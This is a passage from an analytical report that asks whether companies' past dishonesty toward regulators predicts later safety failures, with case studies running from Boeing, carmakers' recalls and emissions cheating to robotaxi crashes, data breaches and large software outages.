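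The pollution settlement was a less useful warning. Massey had dozens of mines, and inspectors could not have used a fine against the parent company to identify which mine was most likely to explode.

### Boeing

Boeing is a rare example of a company that admitted deceiving its safety regulator and then had another safety failure. It had deceived the regulator about the 737 MAX, an airliner with new software that could automatically push the nose down. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Both times the software reacted to false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

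Boeing did not tell key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to the software before they decided what training pilots needed. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the regulator. Boeing admitted responsibility the same day in an agreement that postponed prosecution, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. The deception helped to cause the crashes because it affected what pilots learned about the software. But investigators uncovered it only after the crashes, so it could not have served as a warning of either one.

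Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department to defer prosecution on a fraud charge could have served as a warning of later failures. On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and that nobody had replaced the four bolts that held it in place. The factory had no record of the removal. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

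A forecaster who expected more trouble from Boeing after 2021 would have been right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The two employees had misled the FAA about software and pilot training, while the missing bolts resulted from poor control of factory work. Pressure to deliver aircraft quickly and cheaply could have contributed to both, but that would need separate evidence. In 2022, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for another airliner, the 787, because of production problems. This was a closer warning, since the 2024 failure was also one of manufacturing quality.

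In January 2020 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to French, British and American authorities to settle bribery cases. The two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, so treating any proven dishonesty as a safety warning would have given airlines little help in choosing between them. A narrower rule, covering only deception of safety regulators, would have flagged Boeing alone.

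The courts have closed the criminal case against Boeing. In May 2024, prosecutors declared the company in breach of its 2021 agreement because it had not set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in payments and other commitments, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

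The FAA has meanwhile loosened its restrictions on Boeing based on the company's recent production. After the door-plug failure, it limited Boeing to 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was moving towards 47 a month after an FAA review. The FAA approved the largest MAX model in October. Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported that a new 737 assembly line still needed to pass an FAA audit in late November before it could start deliveries.

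The FAA also tested whether it could trust Boeing to issue final safety certificates again. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and in July it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft. This is better evidence about Boeing's current inspections than a five-year-old fraud case. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and a final check can miss faults from earlier in production. The FAA, which had issued every MAX certificate since 2019, certified the Alaska Airlines jet with the missing bolts.

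### What a regulator could have known in time

Misconduct can help a forecast only from the date it becomes public, and that date can be years after the act.

| Misconduct | When it became public | Next major accident |
|---|---|---|
| BP traders manipulated propane prices in 2004 | June 2006 | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 |
| Massey's mines polluted rivers | By January 2008 | Upper Big Branch, April 2010 |
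| Massey hid hazards from inspectors | Mostly after Upper Big Branch | None under Massey, which another company bought in 2011 |
| Boeing employees misled the FAA | By January 2021 | Door-plug failure, January 2024 |
| BP understated the Deepwater Horizon leak to Congress | After the blowout | Not relevant to Deepwater Horizon |

Deceiving a safety regulator seems more closely linked to accidents than other kinds of dishonesty, but it is also harder to detect before an accident happens. Massey's concealment was especially dangerous because it succeeded in deceiving the regulator.

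### Hindsight

Once we know that a refinery exploded, every earlier complaint about it seems to have predicted the explosion. For example, the safety plan at Texas City included a prediction that someone would die there within 12 to 18 months. The site had recorded 23 deaths in 30 years, or about 0.77 a year. If deaths happened independently at that rate, the chance of at least one was about 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18 months. The true chances were a little lower because some accidents had killed several people at once. Still, the same prediction could have been made in most years and would often have been right without any explosion.

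Other warnings at Texas City are harder to dismiss. The consultants compared the refinery with other workplaces they had studied, and contractors described hazards that they did not see at neighbouring plants. There was also a commercial benchmark for 2004, which was not compiled to explain the explosion. It ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries, and last of the 29 on the Gulf Coast, for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run.

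Even so, three refineries ranked lower than Texas City, and none of them had a disaster like the one there in 2005. Investigators did not search those refineries' files for emails expressing fear, because nothing had exploded there. Suppose 20 refineries had internal studies as alarming as BP's, and one of them exploded. An inquiry into that explosion would find the refinery's study damning, even though the other 19 had similar studies and did not explode. Disaster inquiries rarely report how many companies had similar warnings but no disaster, because they examine companies that had one.

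The Baker Panel partly avoided this problem by examining four BP refineries that had not exploded. It found overdue inspections and tolerance of dangerous practices there too. Those problems may well raise the risk of an explosion, but they were too common within BP to predict which refinery would explode. The panel made no findings about other companies, so it could not say whether the problems were more common at BP, though it suspected that many other companies had similar weaknesses.

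### The missing comparison

Texas City was the third-largest refinery in the United States, so it would probably have had more deaths and violations than a small refinery even if it was run just as carefully. A fair comparison of BP with other oil companies would count fires, explosions and toxic releases in the same way at each company, then divide each company's total by hours worked or barrels refined. It would also leave out the disaster it was meant to predict.

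Neither official investigation of Texas City shows how BP's rate of major process accidents compared with those of its competitors. Nobody could have made that comparison properly in 2005, because the benchmarking firm that ranked refineries did not measure process safety and the industry had no agreed way to count process safety failures. The Baker Panel recommended that BP work with the Chemical Safety Board and others to develop a method, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010.

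In early 2005, just before BP's explosion, a forecaster who judged the oil majors by their known dishonesty could easily have rated Shell a greater safety risk than BP. Shell had admitted in January 2004 that it had overstated its proven oil and gas reserves by about a fifth of the reported total, and that August it agreed to pay American and British regulators about $150 million. BP's propane scheme was still secret.

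Coal mining offers a better comparison, because inspectors visit every underground mine regularly. Upper Big Branch received withdrawal orders at far above the national rate, and the gap was much larger than the gap in crash rates between flagged and unflagged trucking companies. But MSHA highlighted this figure after the explosion, when it had many others to choose from. To test whether such a high rate predicts major accidents, researchers would have to list every mine with a similar rate in 2009 and count how many later had one. A comparison between Massey and other coal companies would also need to adjust for hours worked underground and the methane each mine released.

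Researchers could avoid choosing companies by their outcomes if they scored the conduct of every company in an industry on a fixed date and then waited to see which ones had disasters. For oil majors or aircraft makers, that might take a very long time. Even then, in an industry of six similar companies, the one with the worst conduct would have the next disaster one time in six by chance alone.

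## What do car recalls and test cheating show?

Recalls give researchers far more events to count than explosions or plane crashes do. Carmakers announced 786 recalls in the United States in 2020 alone, according to *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021). But the counts are harder to interpret. General Motors (GM) recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014 (Michigan Public, 2015), including cars with a dangerous ignition switch that it had known about for years. A safety ranking based on recalls would have placed GM far lower in 2014, when it was repairing the cars, than in the years when it was hiding the defect.

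### What a recall measures

A recall requires both a defect and someone willing to act on it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, says that manufacturers start many recalls themselves and that the rest follow NHTSA investigations or court orders. Researchers usually call a recall voluntary if the manufacturer acted alone and mandatory if NHTSA influenced or ordered it. The term "voluntary" overstates how much choice manufacturers have, because they must file a recall within five business days of when they knew, or should have known, about a safety defect, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*.

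Suppose a carmaker's cars have ten serious defects one year and it issues recalls for five, then they have twelve the next year and it issues recalls for four. Its recall count falls by a fifth, but the number of serious defects without a recall rises from five to eight. Recall counts can also depend on publicity. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that the amount of news coverage affected manufacturers' voluntary recalls of serious defects but not their involuntary ones.

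Delay is better evidence of concealment. Honest engineers may need months to find out why a part fails, but years of silence are harder to explain. Records of complaints and deaths also help, because they don't depend on the company admitting anything. If drivers have reported stalling engines to NHTSA since 2010 and the company says it first heard of the problem in 2014, the regulator has good reason to ask for the company's files. These measures have flaws too, since popular models attract more complaints and a family may never learn that a faulty part contributed to a death.

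### How long carmakers wait

Manufacturers must give NHTSA a timeline of the events that led to each recall. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2021), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, collected these timelines for 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. The average time between learning of a defect and recalling the cars ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Larger recalls took longer. Mandatory recalls did too, perhaps because NHTSA steps in when a manufacturer stalls. But a company that recalls its cars within a month leaves NHTSA little time to investigate, so mandatory recalls would tend to be slower even if no manufacturer stalled.

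How manufacturers compare on recall speed depends heavily on when the count starts. Toyota took 429 days on average, one of the longer times. Eilert and colleagues had earlier counted from when NHTSA opened an investigation, and found that Toyota was the fastest, at 214 days. They also found that manufacturers took longer to recall cars with more severe defects, which is worrying if the delay came from reluctance rather than from harder engineering.

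In the newer data, each delay starts on the date the company said it learned of the defect. Astvansh and colleagues checked these dates against complaints to NHTSA and found that only 21 recalls, or 1%, had an earlier matching complaint. They regard this as strong support for the dates. However, a company can learn of a defect from its own tests or warranty claims long before any driver complains to the government. The longest delay among GM's 198 recalls was 2,581 days, or about seven years. Yet GM had known about its ignition switch defect for more than a decade, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). Either the ignition switch recall is missing from the data or its start date is too late.

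Companies may also wait for a rival to announce a recall first. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without recalls, lasted 34 days and included seven or eight recalls after the first. The fall in share price was up to 67% larger for the first company than for those that followed. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, the researchers think companies time their recalls, consciously or not, to limit this fall.

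Recalls could also cluster for innocent reasons. When one carmaker recalls a leaking fuel valve, its rivals' engineers may check their own valves, and many carmakers buy from the same suppliers. But the penalty gives companies a motive to wait. *Before It's Too Late*, which tested a mathematical model against data from the car industry, found that a profit-seeking manufacturer will consider delaying a recall when publicity would do more damage to its sales. If most carmakers respond to this motive, a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence that a carmaker is unusually dishonest.

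### What happens after a recall

A large recall can lead a company to build safer cars. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) followed 27 makes, such as Buick and Lexus, from 1995 to 2011. When a make recalled more cars relative to its sales, injuries from vehicle faults tended to fall two years later. The effect was modest. An increase in recalls equal to about four years of a make's sales was associated with roughly four to seven fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70.

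Owners also reported fewer faults in each make's new cars, which suggests that companies improved their designs or factories as well as repairing the recalled vehicles. Part of the fall in injuries may be a return to normal, since an unusually bad year can bring both more injuries and a large recall. The researchers adjusted for earlier injuries, which should remove some of this effect. They found clear improvement in reliability among makes that the public rated poorly for quality, but not among highly rated ones, so a good reputation gives little reason to expect a company to learn from its mistakes.

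These results compare each make with itself over time, so they don't show that makes with many recalls are safer than others. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, come closer to measuring conduct by separating voluntary recalls from involuntary ones. They found that between 1966 and 1999, a carmaker's voluntary recalls reduced its later involuntary recalls more than its earlier involuntary recalls did. They think this is partly because companies learn less deeply from recalls they are forced to make. But a company that acts early also leaves the regulator fewer defects to find, so its involuntary recalls could fall even if its cars don't improve.

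### Lobbying and good works

A company can also use political influence to avoid a recall. In *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, Singh (2021) studied 636 recalls by 14 carmakers in the United States between 2008 and 2016, excluding those for parts made by outside suppliers, such as airbags. About $417,000 in extra lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and about $1.55 million with one fewer mandatory recall. The average recall covered 247,305 vehicles, so avoiding one would save about $12 million even if it cost only $50 per vehicle.

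The size of this effect is hard to believe. The companies averaged about 1.1 voluntary recalls a quarter, so if the relationship held exactly, another $460,000 of lobbying each quarter would end voluntary recalls. The direction of the effect is more credible, because Singh used a method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. The published version, *Lobbying and Product Recalls* (Singh and Grewal, 2023), also found that media coverage can weaken the effect, as one would expect if influence works best when few people are watching.

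*Corporate lobbying and product recalls* (Giannetti and Srinivasan, 2022) found the opposite pattern among makers of medical devices. In data on 86 American companies from 2005 to 2018, those that lobbied more had more recalls. Giannetti and Srinivasan argue that lobbying makes companies complacent about safety, which could lead them to sell worse products. Both studies could be right about their own industries, but neither shows how many people were hurt. A forecaster who treated recalls simply as a sign of danger would conclude from the car study that lobbying makes cars safer, when fewer recalls may instead mean that defects stay in use.

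A company's social responsibility record can be just as hard to interpret. Researchers tested the theory of moral licensing on recalls of American consumer products other than cars. Companies with strong records were more likely to offer customers a full refund or a replacement instead of a repair or a discount. But they were less likely to recall a product proactively, which usually means before anyone has reported an injury.

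This fits the theory, because customers can easily see that a refund is stingy but can rarely tell whether a company should have acted a month earlier. A simpler explanation may be that a product that sells widely will probably injure someone sooner, which makes the recall look late however quickly the company acts. Either way, a regulator shouldn't take a generous refund as a sign that the company acted promptly.

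### GM and Takata

GM's ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors*, GM did not disclose the defect to NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. It admitted this in 2015, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, according to the department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. IndustryWeek reported a toll of at least 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

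GM admitted concealing the defect for less than two years, so the concealment cannot have caused all the deaths, which occurred over about a decade. But during that time people kept driving cars that GM could have repaired. The death toll was also hard to establish. GM at first linked the switch to 13 deaths. A compensation fund later arrived at 124 after inviting families to apply and examining each claim.

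Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity. In a crash, the propellant could then burn too fast and burst the inflator's metal case, spraying fragments at the driver. The inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Takata failed to notify NHTSA of a defect within the required period, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

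The Takata case shows a limit of judging a carmaker by its own conduct. A carmaker with an honest record could still sell a car with a deadly airbag because its supplier had deceived it. Suppliers played a part in 47% of the recalls that Astvansh and colleagues examined.

### Volkswagen and Daihatsu

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice. The charges concerned emissions and the attempt to hide the cheating, not crash safety.

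The pollution was itself dangerous. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 60 early deaths in the United States. Another MIT-led team estimated that the affected cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Both figures come from air pollution models, and the deaths can't be traced to particular people. But if the European estimate is even roughly right, Volkswagen's cheating killed several times as many people as GM's switch.

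Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, cheated on safety tests. In December 2023 an independent inquiry reported 174 newly discovered irregularities affecting 64 models, some of which other companies sold under their own names. The oldest case dated from 1989. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of relying on the car's sensor. The inquiry blamed extremely tight development schedules.

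Japan's transport ministry withdrew its approval of three models and retested others, then let Daihatsu resume shipping those that met the standards. Daihatsu also recalled more than 300,000 cars whose doors might not unlock after a side impact. There is no known death toll like GM's or Takata's. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because retesting checks whether a car meets the standard and doesn't measure how many people have died in it.

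A small increase in deaths would be easy to miss. If 20 people a year normally died in crashes in a particular model and a hidden flaw raised this to 22, the annual total would often vary by more than that by chance. Investigators could recognise Takata's victims by their unusual wounds, but a death caused by a slightly weaker door looks like any other death in a side impact. The families of people killed in Daihatsu cars also had no compensation fund to apply to, as the families of GM's victims did.

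| Company | What it hid or falsified | Known or estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| GM | A defective ignition switch | At least 124 deaths in crashes |
| Takata | Test data on airbag inflators | More than two dozen deaths in the United States |
| Volkswagen | Emissions on the road | Early deaths from pollution; no known rise in crash deaths |
| Daihatsu | Crash and other certification tests | No known rise in crash deaths |

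### A general trait or a narrower rule?

Volkswagen's cars became dirtier, but there is no sign that they became noticeably worse in crashes, as they should have if dishonesty were a general trait that made every part of a company dangerous. The harm came from the pollution the company had hidden, just as the deaths in the GM and Takata cases came from defects those companies had hidden. These cases support a narrower rule, which is to look for harm from whatever hazard the company concealed. Four famous scandals cannot show how often the rule holds, because a company may never be caught hiding a defect that hurts no one.

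Daihatsu's conduct was also close to the hazard, but it seems to have done much less harm, probably because the cheating had a different purpose. GM and Takata concealed evidence of real failures. Daihatsu's staff often seem to have cheated to save time, and a car that wasn't properly tested might still have passed. So a falsified test is best treated as a missing test until someone finds out what the company knew. Cheating to meet a deadline may also be too common to distinguish one manufacturer from another. In June 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda and Suzuki all admitted irregularities in their certification tests.

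The Daihatsu case shows that dishonesty can spread among people doing the same kind of work. The company admitted in April 2023 to rigging side-impact tests on a few models, and an inquiry then found irregularities in 25 kinds of test. A regulator that learned of the first few cases would have been right to distrust the company's other test results, but would have had much less reason to distrust its tax returns.

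## What do self-driving crashes, data breaches and software failures show?

Massey and Boeing both deceived their safety regulators, but most of the details came out only after people had died. Uber's efforts to avoid officials were public knowledge a year before one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. A regulator could have treated those efforts as a warning, though it is less clear that they would have alerted it to the right danger.

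### Uber

The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017) revealed that Uber had for years used a tool called Greyball in places that resisted or banned its ride-hailing service. The tool used data from Uber's app and other sources to identify officials who posed as riders to collect evidence against Uber drivers, so that the company could avoid giving those officials rides. Within days, Uber said it would prohibit using Greyball against regulators, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017).

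In December 2016, Uber's self-driving division began testing Volvos in California without the permit the state required. According to Fortune (2016), Uber argued that it didn't need one because a safety driver sat in every car. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day, Uber put its test cars on trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit, according to *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016).

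On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely saw them do so.

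The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to use emergency braking if a crash was unavoidable. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had also removed other protections. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference, though Volvo's simulations suggest the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision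 to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's chairman said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

By April 2017, an Arizona official who followed the news could have known about both Greyball and the California permit dispute. The dispute was the better warning because it involved the same division and activity, whereas Greyball belonged to the ride-hailing business and targeted people enforcing taxi laws.

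However, none of the decisions the NTSB criticised involved lying to a regulator, and moving to Arizona was legal. If avoiding regulators contributed to the crash, it probably did so by taking the cars to a state with little oversight of testing. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. But even with a California permit, the company might not have put a second person back in the car.

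The most specific warning was in Uber's own files. Managers seldom checked the videos of their operators, usually only after someone had reported a problem, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. A regulator who had asked for those results would have learned about the danger that killed Herzberg, regardless of how Uber had treated taxi inspectors.

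Uber's conduct changed quickly after the crash. When it resumed road tests nine months later, it left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph. These changes surely lowered the risk to pedestrians, even though Uber's history with Greyball was the same.

### Cruise

The proven concealment at Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, came after the crash. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

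The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise then left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon, though it gave NHTSA the full video the same day. It also left the dragging out of another report ten days after the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. Cruise also admitted that year to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement.

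Cruise filed its false report after the crash, so the report could not have predicted that crash. It might have predicted later ones, but this can't be tested because GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Anyone studying the worst offenders faces the same problem, since some of them close before they build up a later safety record.

A more direct warning came in August 2023, when California asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. A forecaster could also have cited the 2015 admission by GM, Cruise's parent company, that it had hidden its ignition switch defect. But GM bought Cruise only in 2016, and there is no sign that the people who hid the defect were involved with robotaxis. One match between a parent and its subsidiary could easily be a coincidence.

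### Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a low crash rate and a growing list of regulatory problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

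Waymo's own estimate is almost the same. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that, over 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get around a Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo had already faced restrictions after similar incidents in May. It had also recalled thousands of cars over the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After the ban, Waymo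 stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's (2026) *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix, and the other police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that NHTSA is investigating incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, most of them after Waymo said it had installed a fix.

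California's stated reasons were about how the cars drove, not whether Waymo had told the truth, so Waymo isn't an example of a dishonest company with safe cars. But an authority that only counted recalls and enforcement orders would rank Waymo below a rival with 20 cars and no recalls, even if the rival's cars crashed far more often per mile.

The low crash rate doesn't show that California was wrong, either. Waymo reported no injuries from the freeway closure incidents, so they would hardly affect its injury figures, but a car driving among road workers could kill several people at once. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles yet to settle the question of deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

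Waymo's cars still entered construction zones and passed school buses after the company had tried to correct both problems. For a forecaster, this is the most worrying part of Waymo's record. It suggests a weakness in how the company checks its fixes, and is a better clue to the next failure than the number of recalls.

### Data breaches

Data breaches differ from most self-driving crashes because someone chooses the victim. In *Too Good to Be True*, D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) studied whether a company's social record affected its chance of a breach. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Firms perceived to fake social responsibility become targets for hackers, study shows*, they followed 189 companies from 2005 to 2010 and compared outside ratings of the companies' conduct with their publicly known breaches.

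The researchers distinguished good works peripheral to a company's business, such as charitable donations and recycling programmes, from responsibility embedded in how it operates. Insurance Journal's *Social Responsibility Helps Win Against Cyber Risk* (2022) gives diversity initiatives and environmentally friendly products as examples of the embedded kind.

| Company's social record | Chance of a breach |
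|---|---|
| Poor record | No clear difference |
| Peripheral good works | Higher |
| Peripheral good works alongside a poor record | Higher |
| Responsibility embedded in the business | Lower |

The result for poor records matters most here because it directly tests whether badly behaved companies have more of one serious kind of failure, and they did not. One of the researchers, Corey Angst, went further and told the University of Notre Dame that "the opposite is true", but the published finding is only that a poor record made no clear difference. The ratings also measured general social performance, which is much broader than proven fraud or lying to a regulator, so a narrower measure might have given a different result.

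D'Arcy and colleagues suspect that hackers, and perhaps angry employees, attack companies that seem hypocritical. If so, a company's chance of a breach depends partly on how many people dislike it, whereas a refinery's reputation does not affect how fast its pipes corrode. Suppose two companies have equally good security, so that any serious attack has a 1% chance of success. If one faces ten attacks a year and the other faces 30, the first has about a 10% chance of a breach that year and the second about 26%, although neither is more careless.

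Another possible explanation is that managers who spend money on the company's image spend less on security. The study can't rule this out because it uses public data on breaches, and failed attacks rarely become public. Researchers would need to know how often hackers tried to get into each company to separate the two explanations. The data are also old. Most were collected before ransomware gangs began attacking companies on a large scale, and gangs that only want a ransom have little reason to care whether a company's environmental efforts are sincere.

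### Microsoft

In 2023, hackers linked to China stole a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge proof of users' identities, and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts set up to study major hacks, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board also criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct a public explanation of the theft that the company knew was inaccurate.

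The board's findings were unusually good evidence for forecasting, because the board examined Microsoft's culture directly, included an example of poor candour, and published while there was still time to act. Microsoft promised to put security first and tied part of its executives' pay to it. But in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier fix had not fully closed.

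On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service and other office software stopped working for many customers for about 24 hours. People in more than 70 countries reported problems, and Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026, *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World*). Estimates of the insured losses range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*).

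Microsoft blamed the outage on a defect it had unknowingly introduced into Windows in July. Hackers were not involved. But internal memos described in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares ‘Code Red’ After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) suggest that the problem had a longer history. One executive told colleagues that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". This sounds much like Vaughan's account of the engineers who came to accept damage to the shuttle's boosters.

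It is unclear whether the 2024 review predicted the outage, because the review concerned security. A company can be bad at keeping hackers out but good at keeping its services running, much as BP had few injuries at a refinery that was about to explode. But security failures and outages may share a cause. According to another of the memos, an urgent fix had recently taken too long, five or six days, to reach every customer. Slow fixes prolong outages and give hackers more time to exploit a known flaw. If that weakness already existed in 2024, the board's criticism of Microsoft's culture may have been informative about both its security and its outages.

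Still, a large failure at Microsoft over two and a half years was always fairly likely, because the company has more than 450 million commercial users of its office software and hackers constantly target it. Amazon's cloud business had a major outage in October 2025, though no official board had condemned its culture. Showing that the review improved the forecast would require evidence that Microsoft had more trouble than rivals of similar size, and nobody seems to have made that comparison.

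### CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st item in a list of only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

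CrowdStrike had no known history of fraud or of deceiving regulators, so a check of its wider conduct would have given no reason to expect the faulty update. Asking how it tested and released updates would have been much more useful. Its own checks missed the error, and it sent this type of update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. A regulator could have asked about that practice at any time, and the company would have had no obvious reason to lie.

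This is one failure at one company, and a clean public record may only mean that nobody had looked. But the failure resembles accidents caused by technical ignorance rather than dishonesty.

### What makes software different

A single fault in widely used software can reach millions of people at once, which makes a good safety record less reassuring. Suppose a million machines each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about 1,000 fail every year, and a regulator can soon see whether the manufacturer is getting better or worse. If they all run the same program and can only fail together, the average is still 1,000 a year, but none fail in 999 years out of 1,000. A company with that level of risk has a 99% chance of going ten years without a failure. A company ten times as dangerous has a 90% chance, so such a record would barely distinguish them.

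Software also changes much faster than a refinery or an airliner. Computers running CrowdStrike's software were working normally until minutes before they crashed, and Microsoft's defect was only four months old. A crash rate or an outage record may therefore describe versions that customers no longer use. The way a company tests and releases changes probably lasts longer than any one version. This is a reason to give a company's conduct more weight in software than in heavy industry, but only conduct that affects the engineering.

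Regulators also receive few reports. In the United States, operators of self-driving cars must report crashes to NHTSA, and state laws require companies to tell people when hackers have stolen certain personal data. Companies have no general duty to report most other software failures. Even when they have a duty, they can break it, as Cruise did. Uber waited about a year to disclose that hackers had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers in 2016.

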